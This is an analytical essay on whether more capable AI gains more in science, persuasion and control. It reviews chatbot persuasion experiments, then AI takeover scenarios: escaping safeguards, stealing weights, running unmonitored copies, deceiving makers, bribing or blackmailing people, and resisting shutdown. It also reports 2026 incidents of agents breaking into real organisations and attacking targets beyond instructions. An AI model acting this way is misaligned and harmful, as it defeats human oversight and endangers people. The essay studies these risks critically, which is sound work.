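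In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu and colleagues (2025) report a small, early (phase 2a) trial of the drug in 71 patients with the disease. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 ml more air than at the start, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out 20 ml less. This is encouraging, but the groups were small and the margins of error overlapped. The trial mainly tested safety, and only larger and longer trials can show whether the drug works.

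AI sped up the choice of target and the design of the molecule, but the trial still required 12 weeks of treatment and an earlier safety trial in healthy volunteers. If a drug normally takes 12 years from choice of target to approval, and AI cuts the first four years to one and a half, the total falls to nine and a half years, a saving of about a fifth. A larger saving would require trials to become shorter or fail less often. Amodei expects better drugs to achieve this, but a single promising trial cannot show whether drugs designed by AI succeed more often than others.

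### Where the pattern could break

Across these cases, AI has made the fastest progress where existing information determines the answer and a computer can check it quickly. Progress has been slower where someone must first make new measurements, especially on patients. This fits the likelihood-ratio argument, but the cases differ in other ways. For example, companies have put much effort into mathematics, partly because it is easy to check.

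Mathematics also shows that a problem can be very hard even when no data are missing. OpenAI published results on fewer than a tenth of the roughly 4,000 problems it gave its model. Witten guesses that a solution to the second half of the Yang–Mills problem is "pretty far off", because there is no earlier work like Balaban's to build on. He may be wrong, as many forecasters were about the Riemann hypothesis.

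Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI considers the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. How far Yudkowsky is right may depend on how quickly the tests can be run, since a computer can check many short proofs in a minute, while a drug trial can take years.

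Good simulations could change this. Biologists now use AlphaFold's predictions for many purposes that once required a measured structure. If a program could predict just as reliably which drugs will poison the liver, companies could drop many candidates before testing them on anyone. Such a program would probably require a large collection of measurements like the Protein Data Bank, and nobody knows whether the existing records of drug trials are good enough.

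Existing data may also hold more than these cases suggest. One test would be to train a model only on texts from before 1915 and see whether it arrives at general relativity. Unlike the machine with the webcam, this model would have data on Mercury's orbit.

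## Persuasion: how much more a more capable speaker achieves

To persuade people, a machine needs only someone who will talk to it, not a laboratory. Some people therefore expect that a superintelligence could talk almost anyone into almost anything, and many stories of AI takeover include a step that depends on this.

"Almost anything" covers tasks of very different difficulty. A speaker might change someone's opinion about immigration policy, get them to give a pound to charity, or get them to hand over their savings. Success at changing opinions is weak evidence about getting people to hand over their savings, because people usually give up nothing when they change their mind about policy. Researchers now have good measurements for opinions and some for small payments, but almost none for acts that go against a person's strong interests.

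### How gullible people are

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are much harder to fool than is commonly believed. In *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier (2020) argues that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion by religious leaders, politicians and advertisers fail. His reason is partly evolutionary. According to *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, a summary of the book, language could not have evolved if dishonest speakers could easily exploit their listeners, because people who regularly lost out by listening would have done better to stop.

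An earlier review, *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017), describes the defences that psychologists have found in experiments. People compare a message with what they already believe, trust a speaker more if the speaker seems competent and well-meaning, and look for faults in arguments. These defences let good arguments through, since otherwise nobody could learn from anyone else. A machine with excellent arguments might therefore persuade people without getting round their defences.

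The evolutionary argument also allows exceptions, because it requires only that listening to other people was beneficial on average. Reed warblers usually benefit from feeding whatever chick is in their nest, yet cuckoos exploit the habit. A machine would be a new kind of speaker that human evolution did not prepare people for.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host asked Mercier about financial scams, bogus medical treatments and lies about vaccines. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* makes a similar point, accepting that people are discriminating but doubting that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. The reviewer is right to separate the two claims. A swindler who contacts 100,000 people and deceives only ten may still make a good living. A machine that talked to millions of people could also succeed by finding the few who would comply, but this would not help it persuade one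 particular person, such as the engineer who controls its internet access.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest", especially if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. Most experiments since then have tested easier kinds of persuasion.

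### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, has led three of the largest studies. In the first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement, chatted for about nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared their answers with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

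The study varied four things that might make a model more persuasive:

- For scale, each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points to the change in opinion.
- Post-training is the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, which OpenAI had post-trained differently, were 3.5 points apart. That is more than the study would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing.
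- The best prompt told the model to use facts and evidence. It produced a change of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on moral appeals or sympathetic listening did worse than the simple instruction.
- Personalisation, which gave the model information about the participant, added only 0.4 points on average.

The researchers also tried training for persuasion itself. They built a second model to predict how much each draft reply would change the participant's mind, and the chatbot sent the highest-scoring of at least 12 drafts. This method added 2.3 points for the open models they tested and made a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points for the leading commercial models.

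The study shows that size alone is a poor guide to a model's persuasiveness, but size is only one source of general ability, so it doesn't follow that only special training matters. Special training helped the weaker models most. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o came from OpenAI's own post-training, which is secret and may have improved the model in many ways.

The more persuasive models made more factual claims. The researchers counted every checkable statement and found that each additional one was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the versions and prompts they tested, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

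The models were less accurate when they made more claims. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of the claims across the study as accurate. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would change opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

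The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. This is only partly reassuring, because a developer who trains a model to persuade may unintentionally make it less truthful.

### Against debaters and canvassers

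These results didn't show how the models compared with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the first three experiments, they discussed one of ten British policy questions, usually for about 14 minutes.

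To find good human persuaders, the researchers held a tournament for 1,154 ordinary people and kept the best. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours each and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The table shows how far each group changed opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

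| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row comes from an analysis that estimated the AI's effect separately in each experiment. In that analysis, the debaters had trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching. Their own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

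The table also shows that years of competition and careful preparation gave the debaters an advantage of only 3.6 points over ordinary people. The AI's lead over the debaters was slightly larger. That lead is substantial, but far from the power to talk people into anything. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human groups. About half of the initial opponents who talked to the AI did not change sides, even on questions where they had nothing to lose by doing so.

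### Why the number of claims counts as a mechanism

The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To test whether this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. The AI then made an average of 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

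Critics of "because it is intelligent" ask for this sort of explanation. It names a step between the machine's abilities and the result, and the researchers could change that step and watch the result change. It also implies that a machine that makes its case through quantity should lose much of its advantage in a short exchange, or with someone who won't read long messages.

The explanation still has gaps. Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages changed more than the number of claims, though participants' ratings suggest that information was the main loss. Their ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment. It is also unclear why more claims persuade people. Each claim might persuade them a little, a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that convinces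 a particular person, or people might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case.

If people mainly react to the length of the list, Mercier's account is somewhat harder to defend. Participants were almost no more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of that partner's claims were false (the correlation was 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Mercier could reply that people check messages against what they already know, and few people know the relevant statistics about British housing or taxation. But a machine could focus its arguments on such subjects.

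### Whether greater ability keeps paying

The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters, which also implies that its arguments were, per word, about as good as those of some of the best debaters in the world, but no better. Its lead came from producing more arguments. A superintelligence might find much better arguments, but these experiments don't show a machine doing so.

There is some reason to think that better arguments exist. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) treats persuasion through information as a mathematical problem, to explain why it takes people so much work. There are about a billion ways to choose which of 30 facts to mention, and a debater with 90 seconds to reply can consider only a few. A speaker who searched faster might find a selection that works far better, or most of the good selections might work about equally well.

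The measurements so far suggest diminishing returns. If ten times as much computing adds 1.6 points, adding ten points would take about two million times as much, though better training methods could reduce that. The number of claims shows a similar pattern. An increase from 12 claims to 37 accompanied a gain of 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each doubling. If that continued, gaining another 2.6 points would mean giving the reader 74 claims to read.

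Newer models have not clearly been much more persuasive than older ones. The 2026 experiments included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are far more capable than any model in the 2025 study. The models in the 2026 experiments changed opinions by about 13 points on average, less than the 15.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues had estimated for the best combination of older models and methods. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different issues and control groups, but it counts against the idea that persuasion has been improving as fast as ability in mathematics or programming.

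All of these figures come from single conversations between strangers. A machine that talked to someone every day for a year might achieve much more, but nobody has yet measured whether the effects of repeated conversations build up.

### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion wears off. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

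Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect was still present two months later, the longest earlier follow-up. In a 2026 preprint, Costello and colleagues report that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. This counts against the hope, encouraged by the 2024 result, that AI persuades best when the facts support its argument.

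A short-lived effect is enough for some purposes, such as changing voters' minds the day before an election or tricking someone into making a single bank transfer. But a plan that depends on people's continued loyalty would need the machine to keep talking to them.

### From opinions to actions

Someone can agree with a cause without doing anything about it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a chat about something else, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage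 points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The models and prompts that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, the prompt that told models to give facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies. With only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, the study could have missed a moderate link between opinion and action. But it does not support the assumption that the number of claims explains both opinion change and signing.

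The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but they gained extra signatures mainly by persuading existing supporters to sign.

Getting people to donate money is a stricter test of persuasion, though so far it has been tried only with small amounts. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

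The paper describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The AI's lead is well established, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anything from 1.5 to 12 pence. The canvassers also had to type rather than speak to people in person. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1, neither the AI's conversations nor the canvassers' had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

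In all these studies, the participants had agreed to take part and the researchers paid them. Outside a study, most people can ignore a message or close the window, so getting them to stay for 14 minutes may be the hardest part of persuading them.

### Judging the 2025 prediction

In a 2026 essay, oliviahelens writes that evidence is already falsifying Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. One piece of evidence is an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates. But the experiment measured opinions, and its human debaters were not trained persuaders.

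The newer experiments come closer to testing the prediction, because the debaters and canvassers were certainly trained. Whether the results refute it depends mainly on what counts as acting against one's own self-interest. Someone who gives away £1 is £1 poorer, so if self-interest is only financial, the AI has already beaten trained people at this task by a wide margin. But many people want to help children and are glad to have given. Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase more naturally describes acts that people would regret if they understood them, such as sending money to a swindler, and no experiment described here tested whether AI is better than trained people at persuading someone to do such things.

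Their remark about teams and tools also matters, because the debaters and canvassers worked alone and the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, partly to stop them from using AI. If the AI's advantage comes from producing more claims, a team with a searchable file of prepared facts might remove much of that advantage. The prediction as worded has therefore not been refuted, largely because nobody has tested it. The broader claim that AI would not beat trained people at persuasion is now false for text conversations.

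The essay by oliviahelens also mentions suicides that people have linked to chatbots, and a man whose chatbot may have encouraged his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. These cases are a serious reason to think that some people might act against their deepest interests after talking to a machine. They don't establish how often this happens among the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots each week, what the people involved would have done otherwise, or how a chatbot's influence compares with a trained human's.

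A direct test would offer participants a choice between two payments, say £20 and £5, without showing which is which, and have either AI systems or teams of people with prepared material argue for the smaller one. This would measure how often people can be persuaded to act against a clear interest, but the stakes would be low, because ethics committees would not let researchers talk people out of their savings. Evidence about larger losses will probably have to come from fraud records, by comparing how much criminals take per conversation with and without AI.

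## Control: whether takeover scenarios supply the missing steps

People who fear that AI could destroy humanity usually worry that humans will either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The first fear needs little explanation, because people have made weapons out of most powerful inventions. For the second to come true, an AI would have to win a conflict with the people who own its computers and supply its electricity. Persuasion would help, but experiments have so far measured opinions, signatures and donations of a few pence, so they don't show that an AI could persuade a government to surrender.

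If people who warn of a takeover don't say how it would happen, critics reply that they have no mechanism or are relying on a miracle. But if they describe a scenario, critics pick out its least likely step and call the whole thing far-fetched.

An exchange in 2025 shows both halves of the dilemma. Researchers at RAND examined three ways AI might cause human extinction and found all of them very difficult. The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to those three, and that RAND was trying to read the mind of something vastly smarter than its researchers. Readers then complained that the Observatory had not described a route of its own, and one wrote that it "could have done with a concrete example".

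A takeover story is a how-possibly account, which explains how something could happen, like the ladder in Dray's baseball game. Each added detail makes the story easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as told, so showing that one story is improbable proves little about whether a takeover is likely. But without any stories, people can't judge whether there are many routes to takeover or few, and the probability of takeover depends heavily on that.

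### Ten steps or five routes

Suppose a takeover requires ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and that success at one makes no difference to the others. The chance that all ten succeed is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

No single step looks doubtful, yet the plan will probably fail. Now suppose that there are five independent routes to a takeover, each with only a 20% chance. The chance that at least one of them works is

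1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

A critic could show that every one of these routes will probably fail, and a takeover would still be more likely than not.

The second figure depends on the word "independent". Suppose that all five routes need chips, spare parts and electricity that people can't cut off, and that the AI has a 25% chance of securing them. If it succeeds, each route then works 80% of the time, so each still has a 20% chance overall. But the chance that at least one works is now only

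0.25 × (1 − 0.2⁵) ≈ 0.25

Adding a hundred more routes would not raise it above 25%, because they would all fail if the AI failed to secure its supplies.

The ten-step calculation can understate the chance of success. If the only real doubt is whether the AI is capable enough, and there is a 10% chance that it isn't, then each step has a 90% chance of success and so does the whole plan. A capable planner can also try again or change the plan when a step fails. The chance that such a plan succeeds could be anywhere between 35% and 90%, even if everyone agrees about the individual steps.

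In 2022 Nate Soares turned the argument around, arguing that people will survive only if a long list of things goes right. For example, someone has to have a workable plan for using advanced AI safely, and a leading organisation has to adopt it. Researchers have to solve alignment in time, and managers have to be able to tell a real solution from a fake one. There are therefore more ways to reach disaster than safety, and Soares put the chance of disaster within our lifetimes above 90%. He conceded that the items on his list are correlated, since a civilisation competent enough to manage one would probably manage others. Making the list longer can't reduce the chance of survival below the chance that humanity is much more competent than he thinks.

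This is a good reason not to assume that the pessimist always needs the longer chain of events. But the failures on Soares's list could only produce a hostile AI, and none would make that AI win. One reader objected that he had not even stated its victory as a premise. The AI would have to defeat humanity whichever failure produced it, so this is a shared obstacle, like the supply chain above. If ten things have to go right and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, there is a 65% chance that at least one goes wrong. If the resulting AI had a 30% chance of defeating everyone, the chance of disaster would be about 20%.

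*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from MIRI, the institute that Soares leads, partly fills the gap. It argues that an AI able to do science and engineering would have several advantages over people, such as speed and mathematical ability, and that any one of these would let it quickly outperform them. That is plausible for much scientific work, but it leaves open how an AI that excels at science would gain control of anything outside its data centre.

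### Four accounts of how an AI could win

Yudkowsky and Soares devote three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to a story about an AI called Sable. In Kraus's summary (*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, 2025), Sable gets past its safeguards, steals its own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and runs a copy of itself that nobody monitors. It gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Then it improves itself into a true superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants.

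The early steps are specific enough for people to block. Kraus suggests tighter security at AI companies and laboratories, and cheap language models that would read everything a more powerful model writes and look for signs of malice. The later steps are much vaguer. Nobody knows how to turn a very good AI into a superintelligence, or how a superintelligence would build a working microscopic factory. In the scenario, Sable does both mainly because it is intelligent enough.

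This would not trouble Yudkowsky and Soares much. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* stresses that they don't claim a superintelligence would follow any particular steps. They regard the steps as a "hard call" and the outcome as an "easy call", like predicting that an ice cube will melt in a cup of water without tracking its molecules. But people have seen many ice cubes melt. No one has a similar record for superintelligence, so the story of Sable has to provide some of the support that past observations would otherwise provide.

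Kraus also finds the other characters too passive. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects that an AI caused the plague. When the story begins, Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, and Kraus doubts that a world with such capable AI would be so careless. In September 2026 Axios was already explaining how AI might kill everyone. People are clearly more suspicious of AI than the characters in the book, though that doesn't prove they would react well to a real Sable.

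*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, describes a takeover month by month. An American company uses AI to automate its own research, and by late 2027 hundreds of thousands of copies of a model called Agent-4 are working far faster than people can. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. In one of the two endings, the company and the government keep using it because they fear falling behind China. Agent-4 designs its successor to be loyal to Agent-4, officials come to depend on the successor's advice, and both countries let their AIs build robots very quickly. Once the robots can run the economy, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

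This account explains much better than the story of Sable how software gains control of factories. People build the factories and hand them over because each country fears that its rival will do so first. The AI has to deceive its makers, but it does not have to take its electricity supply from them by force. The account is weaker on science and engineering. It estimates how much faster research would go without identifying the discoveries that would produce a superintelligence, and its robot economy grows far faster than any real economy has. In the other ending, the people in charge vote to slow down and humans survive, so takeover is not easy to predict even within the scenario.

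Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could defeat humanity without superior intelligence. Karnofsky assumes an AI that can do whatever a person can do from a computer, but no better. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the computers used to train the first one could run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is over 100 times the number of active and reserve members of the American armed forces, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

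The number of copies is the best-specified step in any of the four accounts, because it follows from a measurable ratio. Karnofsky also says that he is assuming the copies would coordinate against humanity, and leaves the reasons for another essay. His account is weaker on how the copies would survive an attempt to turn them off. At first, hundreds of millions of them would run in a few groups of buildings owned by someone else. Karnofsky writes that they "would likely be able to find some way to achieve security from human shutdown", which is the kind of phrase critics object to.

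Karnofsky gives examples in an appendix. The AI copies might bribe or blackmail people into renting property for them, fake their work so that a company believes its servers are busy making money, or wait until armies have already given them control of drones. These are all possible, and people have done similar things to each other. But the first two would have to stay secret despite involving a very large number of copies, and the third depends on what armies decide. Karnofsky compares the copies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Unlike those people, the copies would need electricity from the civilisation they were attacking.

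RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate, not whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, the report's lead author, says in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

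Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, it would probably not cause human extinction, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. Disease is a more plausible threat, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. An AI would therefore also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, but some industrial gases are so much more potent than carbon dioxide that enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

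Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to carry out any of these plans:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep going after the people who maintained it had died.

RAND therefore has the opposite gap from the book about Sable. It works out how much destruction extinction would take, but explains almost everything before that only with the word "somehow". Its result is also less reassuring than the team's starting hypothesis, because the analysis did not rule out two of the three routes. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND concluded that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own but could do great damage if people gave it the aim, the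 access and the authority.

The Existential Risk Observatory's best objection is that a conqueror rarely has to kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population. An AI that had taken control could then take as long as it liked over anything else, including causing human extinction. It could also make people maintain its power stations, so it wouldn't have to meet the last of RAND's four requirements while it still needed those people.

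Control is an easier target than extinction, as the objection says, but the 0.01% figure does not account for the German army. The Dutch surrendered to an invader that had spent several days defeating their forces and could occupy the country. An AI would need something comparable, such as robots, human allies or a threat that people believed it could carry out repeatedly.

### The dispute over nanomachines

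Yudkowsky had long used an idea like Sable's microscopic factories. In his usual example of how a superintelligence might kill everyone, it would design molecular machines to build "diamondoid bacteria", which would spread through the atmosphere and strike everyone at once. He meant this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and expected a real one to think of something better.

titotal's *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) checked whether the lower bound was realistic. The phrase seems to be Yudkowsky's own, but the underlying idea comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed tiny factories that would assemble materials molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. In the early 2000s a group of researchers set out to build one from diamond-like materials. They hoped to have commercial versions by 2030.

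Their first task was to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At that scale a tool can't just grip something and let it go. titotal compares the job to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the foundation and then ripping your hand away, which may pull the brick away too. In one of the group's simulations, the better of two tool designs failed to leave the atoms behind in four attempts out of five, though a later paper claimed that it would work every time. The calculations also showed that two such tools would fuse if their loaded tips met, which is a serious problem for a factory that uses many of them.

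Only one laboratory tried any of this with real diamond. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, told titotal that his team spent ten months on it and got only a few blurred images of the surface. Without a good image they could not have told whether an atom had landed in the right place, so they switched to silicon. titotal estimates that factories of this kind are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if anyone can build them at all.

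Kokotajlo replied that human progress was irrelevant to whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years. He guessed there was about a 50% chance that they could build some very powerful self-copying factory, though only about 5% that it would use diamond-like materials. titotal also thought it very likely (over 95%) that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is physically possible, but they disagreed about how long it would take. titotal expected experiments to limit the speed, because an AI would have to either work at the pace of human laboratory staff or wait for people to build an automated laboratory. Kokotajlo thought such a laboratory might take less than a year if a whole nation obeyed the AIs. titotal questioned whether that could happen without anyone in that nation warning the rest of the world.

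By this stage the argument had moved from chemistry to control. An AI that already commands an obedient nation has completed most of a takeover before it builds any nanomachines. Kokotajlo admitted that his 50% was little more than a made-up number and said that titotal's figures seemed no better. The same is probably true of any estimate of what a million superintelligences could invent. titotal's evidence about diamond is much firmer, and it counts heavily against the scenario in which an AI builds nanomachines quickly and in secret.

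Other critics think that any such machine would resemble life. *Grey goo is unlikely* argues that controlling single atoms requires a fairly large and complicated arrangement of other atoms to hold them and make them react, which roughly describes an enzyme. In the LessWrong discussion of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, one defender accepted this but answered that highly engineered bacteria would be dangerous enough. Such bacteria are a more plausible weapon than the original machine, but they fall under the disease route that RAND examined.

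Someone in the same discussion asked whether a forecaster should become less confident after changing mechanisms like this. In their example, Alice says that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are sound, Alice says that the ship will hit a sandbar and sink anyway. She could still be right, but her listeners should believe her somewhat less. A defender replied that the real theory was sabotage, and that the boilers were only one example of what a saboteur might do.

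Ruling out one route to takeover lowers the overall probability more if that route was a likely one. With five independent routes at 20% each, ruling out one lowers the chance that at least one works from 67% to 59%. One route at 50% and four at 10% each also give a total of 67%, but ruling out the strongest lowers it to 34%. The effect of ruling out nanomachines therefore depends on how much of the forecast rested on them. Yudkowsky would say very little, since they were only an illustration. But he repeatedly chose them as his clearest case, and people usually choose one of their stronger examples. He had also been wrong about the technology before, guessing in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

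### What AI agents did in 2026

The early steps of these scenarios are less speculative than they once were. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well models can attack simulated computer networks. In 2026 a model completed one of these attacks from start to finish for the first time, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If it were 30%, an attacker that could try ten times would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, provided that nobody noticed the failures and responded. Simulations often leave out the staff who would monitor a real network.

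AI models have also broken into real organisations. On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had misconfigured. Earlier that month, agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI's test was supposed to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

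This is direct evidence for some steps that sceptics could once call science fiction. AI agents can get into systems and coordinate without permission, and they can go unidentified for a while. The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In the book about Sable, the authorities blame human hackers for an AI's attacks. It now looks believable that such a mistake could last a week, though hardly years.

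The attack also bears on Karnofsky's assumption that copies of an AI would work together. Hundreds did, more than most people would have expected in 2022, but roughly 500 did not. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. They were not trying to gain power over anyone, and agents with a shared task may find it much easier to cooperate than agents that have to agree on how to run the world. The motive is only partly comforting, because a fairly ordinary goal was enough to lead them to break into a real company.

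More capable models may do this more often. In another simulation by the AI Security Institute, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its instructions in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. The testers had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block hacking, so the result shows how the model tends to behave without them rather than what customers are likely to see.

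None of this is evidence for the later steps. No AI is known to have kept its computers running when their owners were determined to switch them off, or to have built its own weapon, factory or power station. At Hugging Face, people found the agents and moved to contain them, and OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks. The incidents also provide no evidence that an AI can make itself far more intelligent, which the story of Sable requires but Karnofsky's argument does not.

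They are therefore unlikely to change the mind of a sceptic such as the journalist Timothy B. Lee. The evidence from 2026 supports the part of the story that Lee, according to Adler, already accepted in 2025: that an AI would probably escape from a laboratory at some point, spread across the internet like a virus and do significant damage. He doubted that it could go on to kill everyone, partly because he didn't think being so intelligent would make that much difference.

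### Who has to prove what

Karnofsky thinks that anyone about to build something that could end civilisation should ask why it wouldn't be dangerous, rather than why it would be. On this view, people who want precautions don't need to give a mechanism, as long as nobody has shown a barrier that would stop an AI from taking over.

Society already treats some products this way. A company that wants to sell a new drug has to provide evidence that it is safe, and regulators can refuse it without explaining how it might kill anyone. But the company can first test the drug on a few volunteers. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody could safely run such a trial on a superintelligence, because there might be no chance to try again after the first serious failure. Developers would then lack the usual way to meet the burden of proof. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a reason not to build the machine,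 while their opponents see it as a sign that the standard is impossible to meet.

The opponents have a point, because few people could demonstrate a barrier to every disaster someone else might imagine. Nobody can prove, for instance, that delaying AI won't leave humanity without a cure for some future plague. If the lack of a demonstrated barrier were enough to justify any precaution, it would justify both stopping AI and speeding it up.

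A decision about precautions needs a rough probability, and a mechanism is one source of evidence for it. In the simplest case, a precaution is worth taking if

*p* × *r* > *C* / *L*

where *p* is the probability of the disaster, *r* is the share of that risk the precaution would remove, *C* is what the precaution costs and *L* is what the disaster would cost. A measure that costs a thousandth as much as the disaster and halves the risk is worthwhile if the disaster has more than a 0.2% chance of happening. If the same measure costs a twentieth as much as the disaster, the probability has to be above 10%.

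For extinction, *L* is so large that even a small probability can justify a great expense. Adler calls a risk of 1–2% "absolutely outlandish" to tolerate if people can do anything about it. Vermeer rejects a shutdown, arguing that people value AI's benefits highly and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. Uncertainty alone is a poor reason, since people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. His argument works only if the probability is very low or the lost benefits are very large, and he does not estimate either. Adler does not establish that the risk is as high as 1%. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) raises the more practical objection that researchers have limited resources and other harms from AI are more urgent. That affects *C*, because money spent on one danger is not available for another.

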